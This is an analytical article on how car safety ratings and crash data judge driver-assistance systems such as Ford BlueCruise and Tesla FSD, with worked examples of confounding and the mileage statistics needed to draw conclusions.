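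But the grade also allows a car to wait up to 4.5 seconds, instead of three, before it warns about a long look away. To qualify, the carmaker must vary the warnings with the situation and keep the normal limit where attention matters most, for instance when pedestrians are nearby or a vehicle is three seconds ahead or less. There is a case for this, since drivers may come to ignore a car that warns them too often on an empty road. In San Antonio, however, the road seemed almost empty, and a car can shorten its limit for a vehicle ahead only if it has detected that vehicle.

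It is uncertain whether Euro NCAP's rule on accumulated glances would have helped the San Antonio driver. According to the NTSB, the count of time spent looking away restarts once the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. If he never looked at the road that long between his two alerts, the count had reached ten seconds by the second alert, when he still had time to stop. If he did, it would have reached ten only in the last few seconds, if at all. A warning then might have reduced the impact speed but would probably have come too late for him to stop.

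Locking the driver out of the assistance after three lapses earns a bonus in the grade, but it would not have helped him either. Ford's servers had about 25 minutes of data from his trip, which showed only two alerts of this kind, both in the last half minute.

The star-rating rules also let a carmaker suppress distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided that when a driver is distracted, the car both warns them and makes its emergency systems act earlier. A car could therefore score full marks for responding to distraction and warn the driver only once on a four-hour drive, though it would still have to brake earlier when she looked away.

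European law also requires distraction warnings. The NTSB reports that the requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to every new car since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard, although NHTSA presented early results of its driver-monitoring research in November 2025.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards on 12 March 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine carmakers. None was rated good, the top rating. Lexus Teammate was acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and one of the Nissan Ariya's two systems were marginal, and the other 11, including BlueCruise, were poor.

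| Category | Main requirements | Systems that met all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects a driver who isn't facing the road or whose hands aren't ready, and reacts if something covers the camera or the driver's face | 0 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | Slows within 35 seconds, calls for help and stays off for the rest of the drive | 1 |
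| Lane changes | Driver starts or confirms each one | 12 |
| Restarting in traffic | Doesn't move off by itself if the driver is looking away or the stop has lasted over two minutes | 7 |
| Shared steering | Lane centering stays on when the driver adjusts the wheel | 11 |
| Safety features | Works only with the seat belt fastened and with AEB and lane departure prevention on | 3 |

IIHS designed the tests to cover foreseeable misuse. According to its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), testers cover the camera with foil, drape thin cloth over the driver's face and give the driver a phone-sized foam block to hold. They run most tests three times, in daylight on straight, flat roads, at the speed limit or at 45 mph on a track. A second person watches the traffic when the driver has to look away.

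Ford Authority's *Ford BlueCruise Rated Poor By All New IIHS Ratings System* (2024) reports that BlueCruise scored good for attention reminders, lane changes and shared steering, acceptable for driver monitoring, and marginal for emergency procedures. It met every requirement for attention reminders. It alerted the driver immediately when testers covered her face or the camera, but did not detect when her hands were busy with something else.

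BlueCruise was still rated poor overall because IIHS gives some categories more weight than others and the system didn't meet all the requirements for safety features. One relevant weakness, according to the NTSB, was that a Mach-E driver could switch off AEB and keep using BlueCruise. IIHS's *2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E* lists the car's emergency braking as "Superior", the top rating, for vehicles and for pedestrians by day and night.

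IIHS expected carmakers to improve quickly, since each category had at least one system that did well and software updates could fix some of the faults. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a second round of ratings. Its consumer page, *Partial automation safeguards*, still describes partial automation as a convenience feature that can create new risks by letting the driver's attention wander.

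### Why Consumer Reports and IIHS disagreed

Five months before IIHS rated BlueCruise poor, Consumer Reports had ranked it first. Both tested carefully, but they rated different things.

Consumer Reports also scored driving performance and ease of use, neither of which earns credit from IIHS. Lane centering could wander within its lane without losing points in the IIHS safeguard ratings, as long as the driver could adjust the steering without switching it off. IIHS also marks BlueCruise down for letting drivers turn off AEB, because some do, although a driver who never does will hardly notice.

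Another difference is that Consumer Reports ranked the systems against each other, while IIHS rated them against requirements it had set in advance, which most didn't meet. BlueCruise could therefore come first at Consumer Reports simply because the other systems were weak. This can't fully explain the different results, because IIHS put Super Cruise above BlueCruise and Consumer Reports put it below. BlueCruise's biggest advantage at Consumer Reports was in ease of use, which IIHS doesn't rate. Super Cruise scored higher at Consumer Reports for handling an unresponsive driver, and it was the only system that met all the IIHS requirements for emergency procedures.

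The raters agreed more than their headlines suggest, including about the function that proved inadequate in San Antonio. Consumer Reports gave BlueCruise a high score for keeping drivers engaged, and IIHS gave it full credit for reminding them to pay attention.

The IIHS reminder test measures how long a car takes to react when the driver looks away and doesn't look back. BlueCruise reacts after about five seconds, well within the ten that IIHS allows. The San Antonio driver kept looking up, though, and the test doesn't measure how a car responds when a driver divides his attention for half a minute, which is probably the more common way to read a map while driving. Euro NCAP's rule on short distraction covers this, but the Mach-E it graded in 2021 had only steering-wheel monitoring.

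### Attention over months of use

Test drivers look away from the road when and for as long as the protocol specifies, in a car they may have driven for a few days. This is the right way to find out whether an alert sounds on time, but it can't show how often owners look away, whether they do so more after six months, or what they do once the alert stops.

The NTSB summarises several studies that examined those questions by recording ordinary drivers on real roads. Reagan and colleagues (2021, 2025) found that drivers using partial automation handled and looked at in-car screens and portable devices more than when driving manually. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found that such drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, both on average and in their longest glances. The NTSB gives no figures for the size of these effects.

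Evidence that drivers look away more when using partial automation does not prove that the systems make driving more dangerous. Drivers tend to switch partial automation on when the road is easy, and some would look away more on such roads anyway. A two-second look at the screen is also less dangerous when the car is holding its lane and its distance than when nobody is steering. The extra distraction does harm only if it outweighs that protection, and it matters most when the car fails to respond to something ahead.

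Other evidence suggests that driver assistance can reduce some risks. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, summarises a field study of Cadillac drivers by LeBlanc and colleagues. Hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise engaged than with manual driving or ACC alone in similar conditions. Studies of ACC alone, in simulators and on the road, have found that drivers keep longer gaps, tailgate less and change lanes less often. Longer gaps give an inattentive driver more time to react, which could offset some of the risk from distraction.

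The Cadillac result is encouraging, especially since it compares similar conditions, but hard braking is an imperfect measure of danger. Less of it is good if the driver was following too closely, but hard braking can also mean that the driver saw a hazard late and reacted. Neither Mach-E braked before its fatal crash, so a count of hard braking would have missed both. Super Cruise also monitors the driver with a camera and had one of the three best IIHS safeguard ratings, so the result may not hold for systems that supervise drivers less well.

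Cicchino also points out that people, including some owners, overestimate what these systems can do. She concludes that partial automation should count as a convenience until there is strong evidence that it prevents crashes. IIHS had not changed its view by June 2026, when Jessica Jermakian, its vice president for vehicle research, said of ACC and lane centering in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology."

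Rating programmes could better reflect real use without running their own field studies. When carmakers claim credit for extra ways of keeping drivers engaged, Euro NCAP already asks for evidence that these methods work. Carmakers also have some of the data that would show how attention changes over time. The NTSB describes a programme in which Ford collects records from a limited number of randomly chosen cars with driver monitoring. Each record includes the date, the speed, the odometer reading, whether the driver was looking at the road and whether the car gave an alert.

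With enough of these records, a carmaker could report how many alerts its drivers receive per 1,000 miles in their first and twelfth months. Fewer alerts might mean that drivers had become more attentive, or that they had learned to look up just often enough to avoid them. Ford's system would classify the driver as attentive during the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash.

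## Differences between the rated car and the car on the road

A rating describes one version of a car, with one set of software, tested under one year's rules. An owner's car may be ten years old, have different sensors or newer software, work differently in the owner's market, or have some safety functions switched off. Any of these differences can make the rating a poor guide to that car, however realistic the tests were and however carefully the owner drives.

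### Tesla's switch from radar to cameras

In spring 2021, partway through a model year, Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y. The new cars relied mainly on cameras for AEB, FCW and partial automation, and Tesla warned that some features might be "temporarily limited or inactive" at delivery. Three US organisations had rated the versions with radar and had to decide how to treat the new ones.

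NHTSA removed all four checkmarks from cars built on or after 27 April but left their five stars for crash and rollover safety, according to Claims Journal's *Consumer Reports Drops ‘Top Pick’ Rating for Tesla Model 3* (2021). The agency said it had no test results for the change, according to ABC 17 News' *Tesla Model 3 loses key Consumer Reports rankings*. Consumer Reports, which requires AEB and FCW for its Top Pick award, withdrew the award because of NHTSA's decision, without running a new test. IIHS let cars with radar keep its top award and said it would test the new system, according to *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* (Krisher, 2021).

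| Model 3 | Functions listed by NHTSA | IIHS | Consumer Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| With radar | FCW, lane departure warning, both forms of AEB | Top Safety Pick+ | Top Pick, score of 78 |
| Without radar, late May 2021 | None | No award until tested | No award, score of 75 |
| Without radar, late June 2021 | Lane departure warning | Top Safety Pick+ | Top Pick |

In June IIHS tested a new Model 3, which did as well as the version with radar, and rated its AEB Superior for avoiding other vehicles. But Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* notes that NHTSA's website still showed no AEB or FCW for the car, so a buyer who checked there would have concluded that it had no AEB. NHTSA gives a checkmark only if it has a test result or the carmaker's word, so a missing checkmark can mean that a car has no AEB, that its AEB failed, or that nobody has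 supplied a result. Consumer Reports asked Tesla whether it had delivered any cars without working AEB or FCW, and Tesla did not answer.

The three organisations were right not to extend a rating to an untested car, even though the new system turned out to be as good as the old one. They could act quickly because Tesla had told NHTSA and IIHS about the change. A software change is much easier to miss than the removal of a radar.

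IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* lists two ratings for avoiding pedestrians in a single model year. In a 25 mph test with a child dummy crossing the road, the version with radar slowed by only 5 mph, while the camera version avoided the dummy. The change in sensors doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because in June the camera version had earned the same Advanced rating as the radar version. IIHS (2021) raised the camera version's rating to Superior in December, after a software update.

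IIHS nevertheless sorts the two ratings by build date. It lists a Model 3 built in May 2021 as Superior, which is accurate only if the car has the update. The cut-off dates also differ, so NHTSA would treat a car built on 28 April as new, while IIHS would treat it as old. NHTSA still uses build dates, and its 2026 pass for the Model Y covers only cars built on or after 12 November 2025. NHTSA did not say what changed that day.

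### Software updates after the test

Updates can also take a function away. In 2018, some Tesla owners lost AEB for more than a day after an update. Consumer Reports found that Tesla had also sold some Model X cars in 2016 without active AEB and took six months to correct this with an update.

Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) requires the test car to have the latest software for that model. Euro NCAP publishes the version number shown on the car's screen, which identifies the software more precisely than a build date and lets owners compare it with the version in their own cars.

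Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) requires the carmaker to confirm each year that a rated car's hardware and software have not changed, or that any changes would leave its test scores within 10 percent of the originals and its star rating no lower. Without that confirmation, Euro NCAP suspends the rating. The requirement covers over-the-air (wireless) updates, but Euro NCAP relies on the carmaker to report them. A carmaker that sends monthly updates could change the software a dozen times between confirmations.

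In 2024, Euro NCAP graded the highway assistance of the 2022 Atto 3, made by the Chinese carmaker BYD, "Not Recommended" because it responded poorly to other vehicles and did too little when the driver was unresponsive. EVMagz reports scores of 55 percent for Assistance Competence and 35 percent for Safety Backup, which total 90 points, ten short of an Entry grade. After an over-the-air update, the same cars scored 60 percent for Assistance Competence and were graded Moderate. A Moderate grade requires 120 points, so the Safety Backup score must have risen from 35 to about 60. The 2025 model, which has a new system, was graded Good. A buyer considering a used Atto 3 therefore needs to know its model year and whether the previous owner installed the update.

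### Markets and options

The Mustang Mach-E that Euro NCAP graded in 2021 had Co-Pilot360, which required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The two cars in the fatal US crashes were running BlueCruise 1.0 in hands-free mode. The NTSB found that this version was installed at the factory and was still the most recent.

The European car also had a camera facing the driver, but Ford did not use it for the monitoring that Euro NCAP tested. Euro NCAP gave the car only 10 of the 25 points for driver monitoring (*Ford Mustang Mach-E*, 2021). BlueCruise, which tracked the driver's gaze, might have done better. But a hands-free system might have lost points for its advertising, and it lets the driver do less. So a US buyer could not have known whether the European grade was too high or too low for her car.

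Part of the difference comes from the law. In 2021, the United Nations steering regulation that European countries follow required lane centering to warn a driver who let go of the wheel. Britain approved hands-free BlueCruise on motorways in April 2023, and several other European countries have since allowed it. Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) covers hands-free driving. For example, it requires a car that stops steering to alert a hands-free driver with a sound, because the driver would not feel the wheel vibrate.

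A safety function that works in one market may not work in another, even if it has the same name. Euro NCAP sometimes republishes ratings from ANCAP, its Australasian counterpart, but it repeats the speed limit detection tests because a system may recognise one region's road signs and not the other's.

Variants of a model can also differ within a single market. Euro NCAP normally tests only the best-selling variant, even if others might do worse. Another variant can share the rating if it is similar enough or if the carmaker supplies data, often from its own tests, showing that it scores about as well. Euro NCAP lists which variants the rating covers.

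Equipment that owners pay for by subscription generally does not count towards the star rating. A carmaker that earns a second, higher rating with an optional safety pack, as Cupra did for the Raval, must commit to selling the pack with at least half of cars. Up to half of buyers may therefore have the lower-rated car, though Euro NCAP requires advertisements to show both ratings.

### Settings

The carmaker's staff may not change the car's settings during a Euro NCAP test of highway assistance, but an owner can choose any settings, including some that a safety engineer would not choose.

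The NTSB made three criticisms of what BlueCruise allowed. The first was that a Mach-E driver could switch off AEB and keep using BlueCruise, even hands-free. The harm is limited because AEB came back on the next time the car started, and the driver could not disable FCW at all. The setting made no difference in either fatal crash, because AEB was on but did not act. It matters for other drivers because partial automation makes inattention more likely, and AEB is meant to protect inattentive drivers.

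The NTSB also criticised how BlueCruise handled speed. Ford's Intelligent ACC function adjusts the car's speed to the limit it detects from road signs and a digital map. Drivers could use BlueCruise without this function, or set the function to go up to 20 mph over the limit.

The third criticism concerned work zones. BlueCruise kept working in them unless lane closures or narrow lanes prevented it, and a lower speed limit had no effect unless Intelligent ACC was on. The car also did not require more attention from the driver there.

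In the Philadelphia crash, the Mach-E was doing 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The car did not record whether Intelligent ACC was on. The NTSB inferred that it was off, because the function would have allowed at most 65 mph, 20 over the limit. That inference depends on the camera having read the work-zone signs. The car's map still had the normal limit of 55, which would have allowed 75 mph.

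Even if Intelligent ACC had been on and had detected the lower speed limit, it could still have let the car travel at 65 mph, with about 80 percent of the kinetic energy it had in the crash. At that speed, ACC could have braked for a stationary car, because Ford ruled out such braking only above 65 mph, but the sensors detected the Elantra too late for braking to help much.

Euro NCAP's report on the European Mach-E credited Ford with combining map and camera data to handle both fixed and temporary speed limits. A rating can record that a car has such a function but not whether drivers leave it on. The NTSB recommended that Ford make BlueCruise work only when automatic emergency braking is on, and set Intelligent ACC's speed tolerances to discourage excessive speeding.

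### Old ratings

Under Euro NCAP's current rule, a rating from 2023 or later is valid for the rest of the three-year period in which the car earned it, plus two more periods. Cars rated from 2026 to 2028 therefore all keep their stars until the end of 2034, which is almost nine years for a car rated in January 2026 and six for one rated in December 2028. On its consumer page, Euro NCAP still tells buyers that ratings last up to six years, the maximum under its earlier rules.

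Two cars with valid five-star ratings may have met quite different requirements. The BMW iX3's five stars from July 2026, for example, may remain valid until 2034, after the stricter 2028 thresholds take effect. Advertisements that show only the stars omit the rating year, which is essential for interpreting them.

Euro NCAP lets ratings expire because its tests change, not because the cars become less safe. Auto Express compared a new Dacia Jogger, a cheap seven-seater with one star under the 2022 rules, with a 2015 Kia Sorento, which had earned five stars eight years earlier. The magazine points out that many people who consider a Jogger would otherwise buy a used car at a similar price. These buyers cannot tell from the ratings which car is safer.

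NHTSA's star ratings are easier to compare across years because the programme has changed little, but they are less useful for telling new cars apart.

### Designing for the test

Carmakers respond to ratings. Consumer Reports notes that Ford, Hyundai, Fiat, Toyota and Volkswagen have all updated cars between major redesigns to improve their safety scores. Ratings are meant to encourage such changes, which are a problem only if they improve test results without making the car safer on the road.

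The clearest example of that problem comes from crash protection. In one IIHS test, only the outer edge of the car's front hits a barrier, originally on the driver's side alone. In 2016, IIHS ran the test on the passenger side with seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one did equally well. The other manufacturers had protected the driver better than the passenger, and IIHS later began rating both sides. (The 2021 Model 3 got the top rating on both, though Tesla ran the passenger-side test itself.)

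Carmakers could find driver assistance easier to tune to the tests, because the test procedures are public and software is cheaper to change than a car's structure. For example, a system might learn to recognise the standard dummy car better than real cars.

Euro NCAP requires test cars to match those on sale and has rules to prevent or detect cheating. Its protocol calls for random selection of test cars. If inspectors find a prototype part, Euro NCAP repeats the test and takes the carmaker's next two models from places such as dealers' stock, at least a month after the first customers get their cars. Laboratories also choose some test speeds at random. But carmakers often pay for the tests of their own models, and whoever pays normally chooses the laboratory. No make may use the same laboratory more than three times in a row.

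These rules make it hard for a carmaker to submit a specially prepared car for testing, but they cannot stop it from concentrating on the situations that earn points. This focus is often worthwhile because the collisions in Euro NCAP's basic AEB tests are common, so a carmaker that works only on those tests can still prevent many crashes. If Tesla updated the Model 3 to earn a better pedestrian rating, a child who steps in front of one probably still benefits.

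The greater danger is in what carmakers neglect. Before the 2024 crashes, no US rating measured how adaptive cruise control responded to a stopped vehicle. There is no evidence that ratings influenced Ford's 65 mph rule, but removing the rule would not have raised the Mach-E's score in any of them.

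## How crash rates are measured

To find out whether cars with better-rated systems hurt fewer people, researchers need to count each system's crashes, measure its exposure (such as miles driven), and compare the resulting crash rate fairly with the rate for similar driving without the system. All three are hard to do for partial automation, and an unfair comparison can make a system that has no effect appear to reduce crashes.

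### How a useless system can look safe

According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26 percent of all miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had 10 percent of the crashes. Their crash rate per mile was therefore about a third of the rate on other roads.

Suppose ordinary cars have one crash per million miles on motorways and three per million on other roads. If they do a quarter of their miles on motorways, their overall rate is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A carmaker sells an assistance system that has no effect on crashes. Drivers use it mostly on motorways, it comes only on new cars, and its buyers are more careful than average.

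| Group | Crashes per million miles | Times fewer than average |
|---|---|---|
| Average car, all roads | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| With 90 percent of miles on motorways | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Also in newer cars, which crash 20 percent less | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Also with careful owners, who crash 25 percent less | 0.72 | 3.5 |

The carmaker can truthfully advertise that the average car crashes 3.5 times as often as cars using its system. But the same owners, in the same cars and on the same roads, would have the same rate of 0.72 crashes per million miles with the system off. The comparison could even hide harm, because if the system made crashes 50 percent more frequent, its rate would be 1.08, still less than half the average.

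Statisticians call this confounding. The groups differ in something besides the system, and that difference affects how often they crash. Comparing motorway miles only with other motorway miles would remove the largest confounder in this example, but the newer cars and careful owners would still make the system look 1.7 times safer than average.

### How many miles it takes

Chance also distorts measured crash rates, especially for deaths, because they are so rare. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven. That is about one death for every 91 million miles.

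Suppose drivers have used a system for *m* miles and nobody has died. If the true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths is e^(−rm). To be 95 percent confident that the system is no worse than the national average, that chance must be at most 5 percent when *r* is the national rate:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so rm = ln 20 ≈ 3, and m ≈ 3 ÷ r

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's death rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles takes about 273 million miles without a death, or about 430 million with one. The required distance grows as roads get safer. With no deaths, it was 252 million miles at the 2024 rate of 1.19, and it would be 303 million at the 0.99 that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates for the first quarter of 2026.

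This is a low bar, since the national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and dangerous rural roads. Showing that a system saves lives takes far more driving. Suppose it cuts deaths by 20 percent, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this at 95 percent confidence. If *N* is the number of deaths expected at the national rate, the system prevents 0.2*N* of them on average, and that must stand out from random variation of roughly √N:

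0.2N = 1.645√N + 0.842√(0.8N), so N ≈ 144

At the national rate, 144 deaths would occur over about 13 billion miles of driving, 48 times the earlier mileage. This is enough only if researchers already know the death rate for the same driving without the system. If they have to measure it in a comparison group of equal size, each group needs about 25 billion miles.

No ordinary model covers 13 billion miles with its assistance system on. The roughly 129,000 Mach-Es in NHTSA's BlueCruise investigation would need 34 years to do so if each travelled 3,000 miles a year with the system on, and Ford would have replaced the software many times by then. For a model that sells a few thousand a year, deaths alone will never show whether its assistance is 20 percent better or worse than average.

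Researchers need fewer miles of driving data if they include less serious crashes. Electrek reports that Tesla estimates one major collision every 660,000 miles for the average US vehicle. At that rate, 144 major collisions would occur in about 95 million miles. But a system that reduces crashes may not reduce deaths. It might prevent many bumps in slow traffic and still fail to respond to the rare stopped car when traveling at 75 mph.

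The two fatal BlueCruise crashes, which killed three people, do not give a rate either. If drivers had covered 100 million miles with BlueCruise by then, the death rate would be almost three times the national rate, but over a billion miles it would be about a quarter of it. Even if the mileage were known, the rate would be very uncertain, because two crashes are consistent with a long-run average of anything from 0.24 to 7.2 crashes over the same distance. Investigators could still learn a lot from the crashes without a rate, including that Ford's ACC did not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed.

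### The federal crash reports

The main public count of US crashes under partial automation comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires named carmakers to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems, and developers of more automated vehicles to report theirs. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. A carmaker must report a crash on a public road if the Level 2 system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash did any of the following:

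- killed someone
- sent someone to hospital for treatment
- struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other person outside a car
- set off an airbag in any vehicle involved.

Because braking switches the system off, a crash in which the driver braked one second before impact would go unrecorded without the 30-second rule. The rule also includes crashes that the system had nothing to do with, such as when another driver runs into the back of a car that is using lane centering. A report therefore establishes that the system was on shortly before the crash, not that it caused the crash.

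The 2025 amendment removed towing as a reporting criterion for crashes involving Level 2 cars but kept it for more highly automated vehicles. (The NTSB's 2026 report still lists towing among the Level 2 criteria.) NHTSA also gave carmakers five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency often did not follow up for several days anyway. Because of the towing change, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not by itself mean fewer crashes.

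A larger gap in the order is that a carmaker can report only the crashes it hears about. The NTSB counted 2,439 reports filed by Tesla from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. The next highest carmaker filed 99, another filed 60, Ford filed 35, eight filed between 10 and 31, and nine filed fewer than ten.

Tesla learned of 83 percent of the crashes it reported from data its cars send automatically. Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag went off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. The Philadelphia car had called 911 automatically, but the data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that it was.

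Both crashes were fatal, and Ford could easily have missed them. The NTSB concluded that the database probably undercounts such crashes, and recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of a crash automatically.

Remote reporting explains only part of Tesla's lead. Without the 83 percent of its reports linked to remote reporting, Tesla would still have about 415, four times as many as the next carmaker. Its drivers may use partial automation for more miles, or crash more often while using it, but the database cannot show which. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that carmakers do not have to submit how many cars they have sold or how far those cars have travelled, and that the agency has not adjusted the counts for either.

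Reported crash counts cannot rank manufacturers by safety. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same mileage, but one learns of 95 and the other learns of ten. The first looks almost ten times as dangerous because it learns of more of its crashes. A carmaker that improved its crash detection would also report a higher crash rate.

Changes over time are nearly as hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. That is the highest monthly figure so far, but without the miles driven that month, it is unclear whether drivers used the systems more, the systems became more dangerous, or both.

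Outsiders often cannot examine individual crashes either. Carmakers may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) ask how much the public can learn from records with so much removed.

### Tesla's miles per collision

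Tesla publishes the mileage that the federal database lacks. Its safety page compares manual driving with FSD (Supervised), the current name for Full Self-Driving. Tesla counts a collision as major mainly when an airbag or similar single-use safety device deploys. Electrek gives the 2026 figure for driving with the system on, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the figures for manual driving.

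| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety functions such as AEB | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| Average US vehicle | 660,000 |

The headline comparison is between the first and last rows, which differ by a factor of eight. That is the product of three smaller factors. Teslas with FSD on go 2.4 times as far between major collisions as manually driven Teslas with active safety functions. Those go 2.6 times as far as Teslas without such functions, which go 1.3 times as far as the average vehicle. Only the factor of 2.4 is relevant to whether turning FSD on makes a Tesla safer.

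In November 2025, Tesla counted 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles driven with FSD on in North America, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). With that many collisions, random error is only about 7 percent either way. The larger problems are confounding and differences in what Tesla counts.

Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, makes the most detailed case against the figures. The average US car is more than 12 years old and often lacks safety equipment that new cars have. The Teslas without active safety functions are also old, from before 2014. For highways, Koopman calculated that a fair baseline would cut Tesla's claimed advantage from 5.9 times to 1.8, even if the rest of the analysis were sound. He doubts that it is:

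- Drivers probably use FSD on easier miles. There are reports that it switches off in sun glare, for example, which leaves those miles to the human driver.
- Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the last five seconds, not 30. A driver who takes over eight seconds before a crash does not count against it.
- The US average includes crashes in which a car was towed but no airbag went off. Tesla's own count does not.
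- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.
- Owners who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live in areas with better roads.

All of these would make FSD look safer, though Koopman does not conclude that it is dangerous. He thinks a fair comparison might or might not find it worse than manual driving, and that Tesla's report gives no way to tell. At least one error would make it look less safe. Tesla takes its US average from police-reported crashes, but it cites an estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes with only property damage are never reported to police, so the true US crash rate may be higher.

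Tesla defends its method by saying the comparison with its own manually driven cars is the most direct, because both groups belong to the same fleet and report crashes in the same way. It uses the US average only as support and acknowledges that its assumptions could raise or lower that average. It calls the improvement "clear and undeniable."

Comparing crash rates within the same fleet with the system on and off addresses the objection about older cars but not the one about easier miles, because even the same car on the same day can face quite different conditions with the system on and off. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that also questions Tesla's methodological choices and cites a Reuters investigation into doubts among Tesla's own AI trainers.

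Tesla is more cautious about its crash figures when it writes for regulators. Its *Article 39*, a submission for approval in Europe, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety functions, separately for each class of road. The rate of major collisions with FSD is 69 percent lower on arterial roads, 50 percent lower on urban collector roads and 40 percent lower on local streets. But Tesla says that it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are not causal estimates.

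These are the most informative figures that Tesla has published. Confounding could explain the whole 40 percent difference only if manual miles on local streets were about 1.7 times as dangerous as FSD miles. That is possible if drivers take over at night, in rain and at awkward junctions, but nobody outside Tesla can check. The figures also cover the system with a supervising driver, so they do not measure how well the car would do on its own.

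Separating road types also matters for tracking FSD over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter, calculates that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. With the crash rates in the invented example, that shift would raise the overall rate by 7 percent even if the system drove as well as before. Motorhead also reports that airbag crashes on highways rose 160 percent in a year. A change in the mix of roads cannot explain that increase, but growth in highway miles might account for much of it.

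Tesla's early European figures cover too few kilometres to give a precise crash rate. According to the electric-car site zecar, Tesla reported no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres with FSD on during the first four months after EU countries began approving it. Dividing that distance by three, the usual rule when no events have occurred, shows that the true rate could still be as high as one collision per 14 million kilometres. By September there had been three highway collisions and nine on other roads in about 102 million kilometres of driving, according to Webull's summary of a Reuters report. Tesla's claimed advantage over manual driving had fallen from 5.2 times to 4.1 times. With only 12 collisions, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 2.3 to 7.9 times.

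### Insurance claims, police reports and matched cars

Researchers outside the car companies mostly compare the crash rates of cars with and without a system, using records that insurers or the police keep for other purposes.

| Source | Crashes counted | Exposure | Was the system on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order | Serious ones the carmaker hears of | None | Yes, within 30 seconds |
| Carmaker's own data | Those the car's sensors report | Miles with the system on | Yes |
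| Insurance claims | Any that lead to a claim | Years of insurance | Unknown |
| Police reports | Any the police record | Miles, if researchers can obtain them | Unknown |

Insurance claims are plentiful and include many small crashes never reported to the police. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, compares claims per insured year for cars with different equipment. Claims for damage to other people's property are a rough guide to rear-end crashes, because the driver behind usually pays. But as Cicchino notes, the institute could not isolate particular crash types or motorway driving. If a system prevents a tenth of motorway crashes, and those are a tenth of all crashes, claims would fall by only 1 percent.

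Police reports include the type of crash and where it happened, so researchers can focus on the crashes that a system might prevent. The reports are less complete than insurance claims, and the police usually cannot tell whether lane centering was on.

Cicchino used police reports from 17 states in a matched study, which compares cars that are as similar as possible apart from the system. BMW and Nissan supplied data on each car's equipment by vehicle identification number. She counted rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways and similar roads. She measured exposure in average miles per day, calculated from the change in odometer readings between inspections, services and sales, and adjusted for the state, the driver's age and sex, the model year and the car's other safety functions.

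She also checked crash rates on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use partial automation. If cars with the system have fewer crashes there too, something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the difference. Carmakers could run the same check on their own figures.

Matching cannot always isolate the effect of one function, because carmakers sell functions in packages. Cicchino found that on some BMWs, AEB worked at any speed if the car also had ACC, but only up to 35 mph if it did not. She could not separate the effect of ACC from that of better AEB, so she left BMW's rear-end crashes out of the study. She also could not tell which Nissans had the better headlights.

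Comparing cars by equipment also dilutes any effect. If a system prevents 20 percent of crashes while it is on, and owners use it for 30 percent of their motorway miles, their motorway crashes fall by only 6 percent. A study would need a great deal of data to detect that, so finding no difference is weaker evidence against the system than it may seem. But this comparison avoids the worst problem with Tesla's figures. It counts every mile owners drive, with the system on or off, so handing difficult miles back to the driver does not improve the result.

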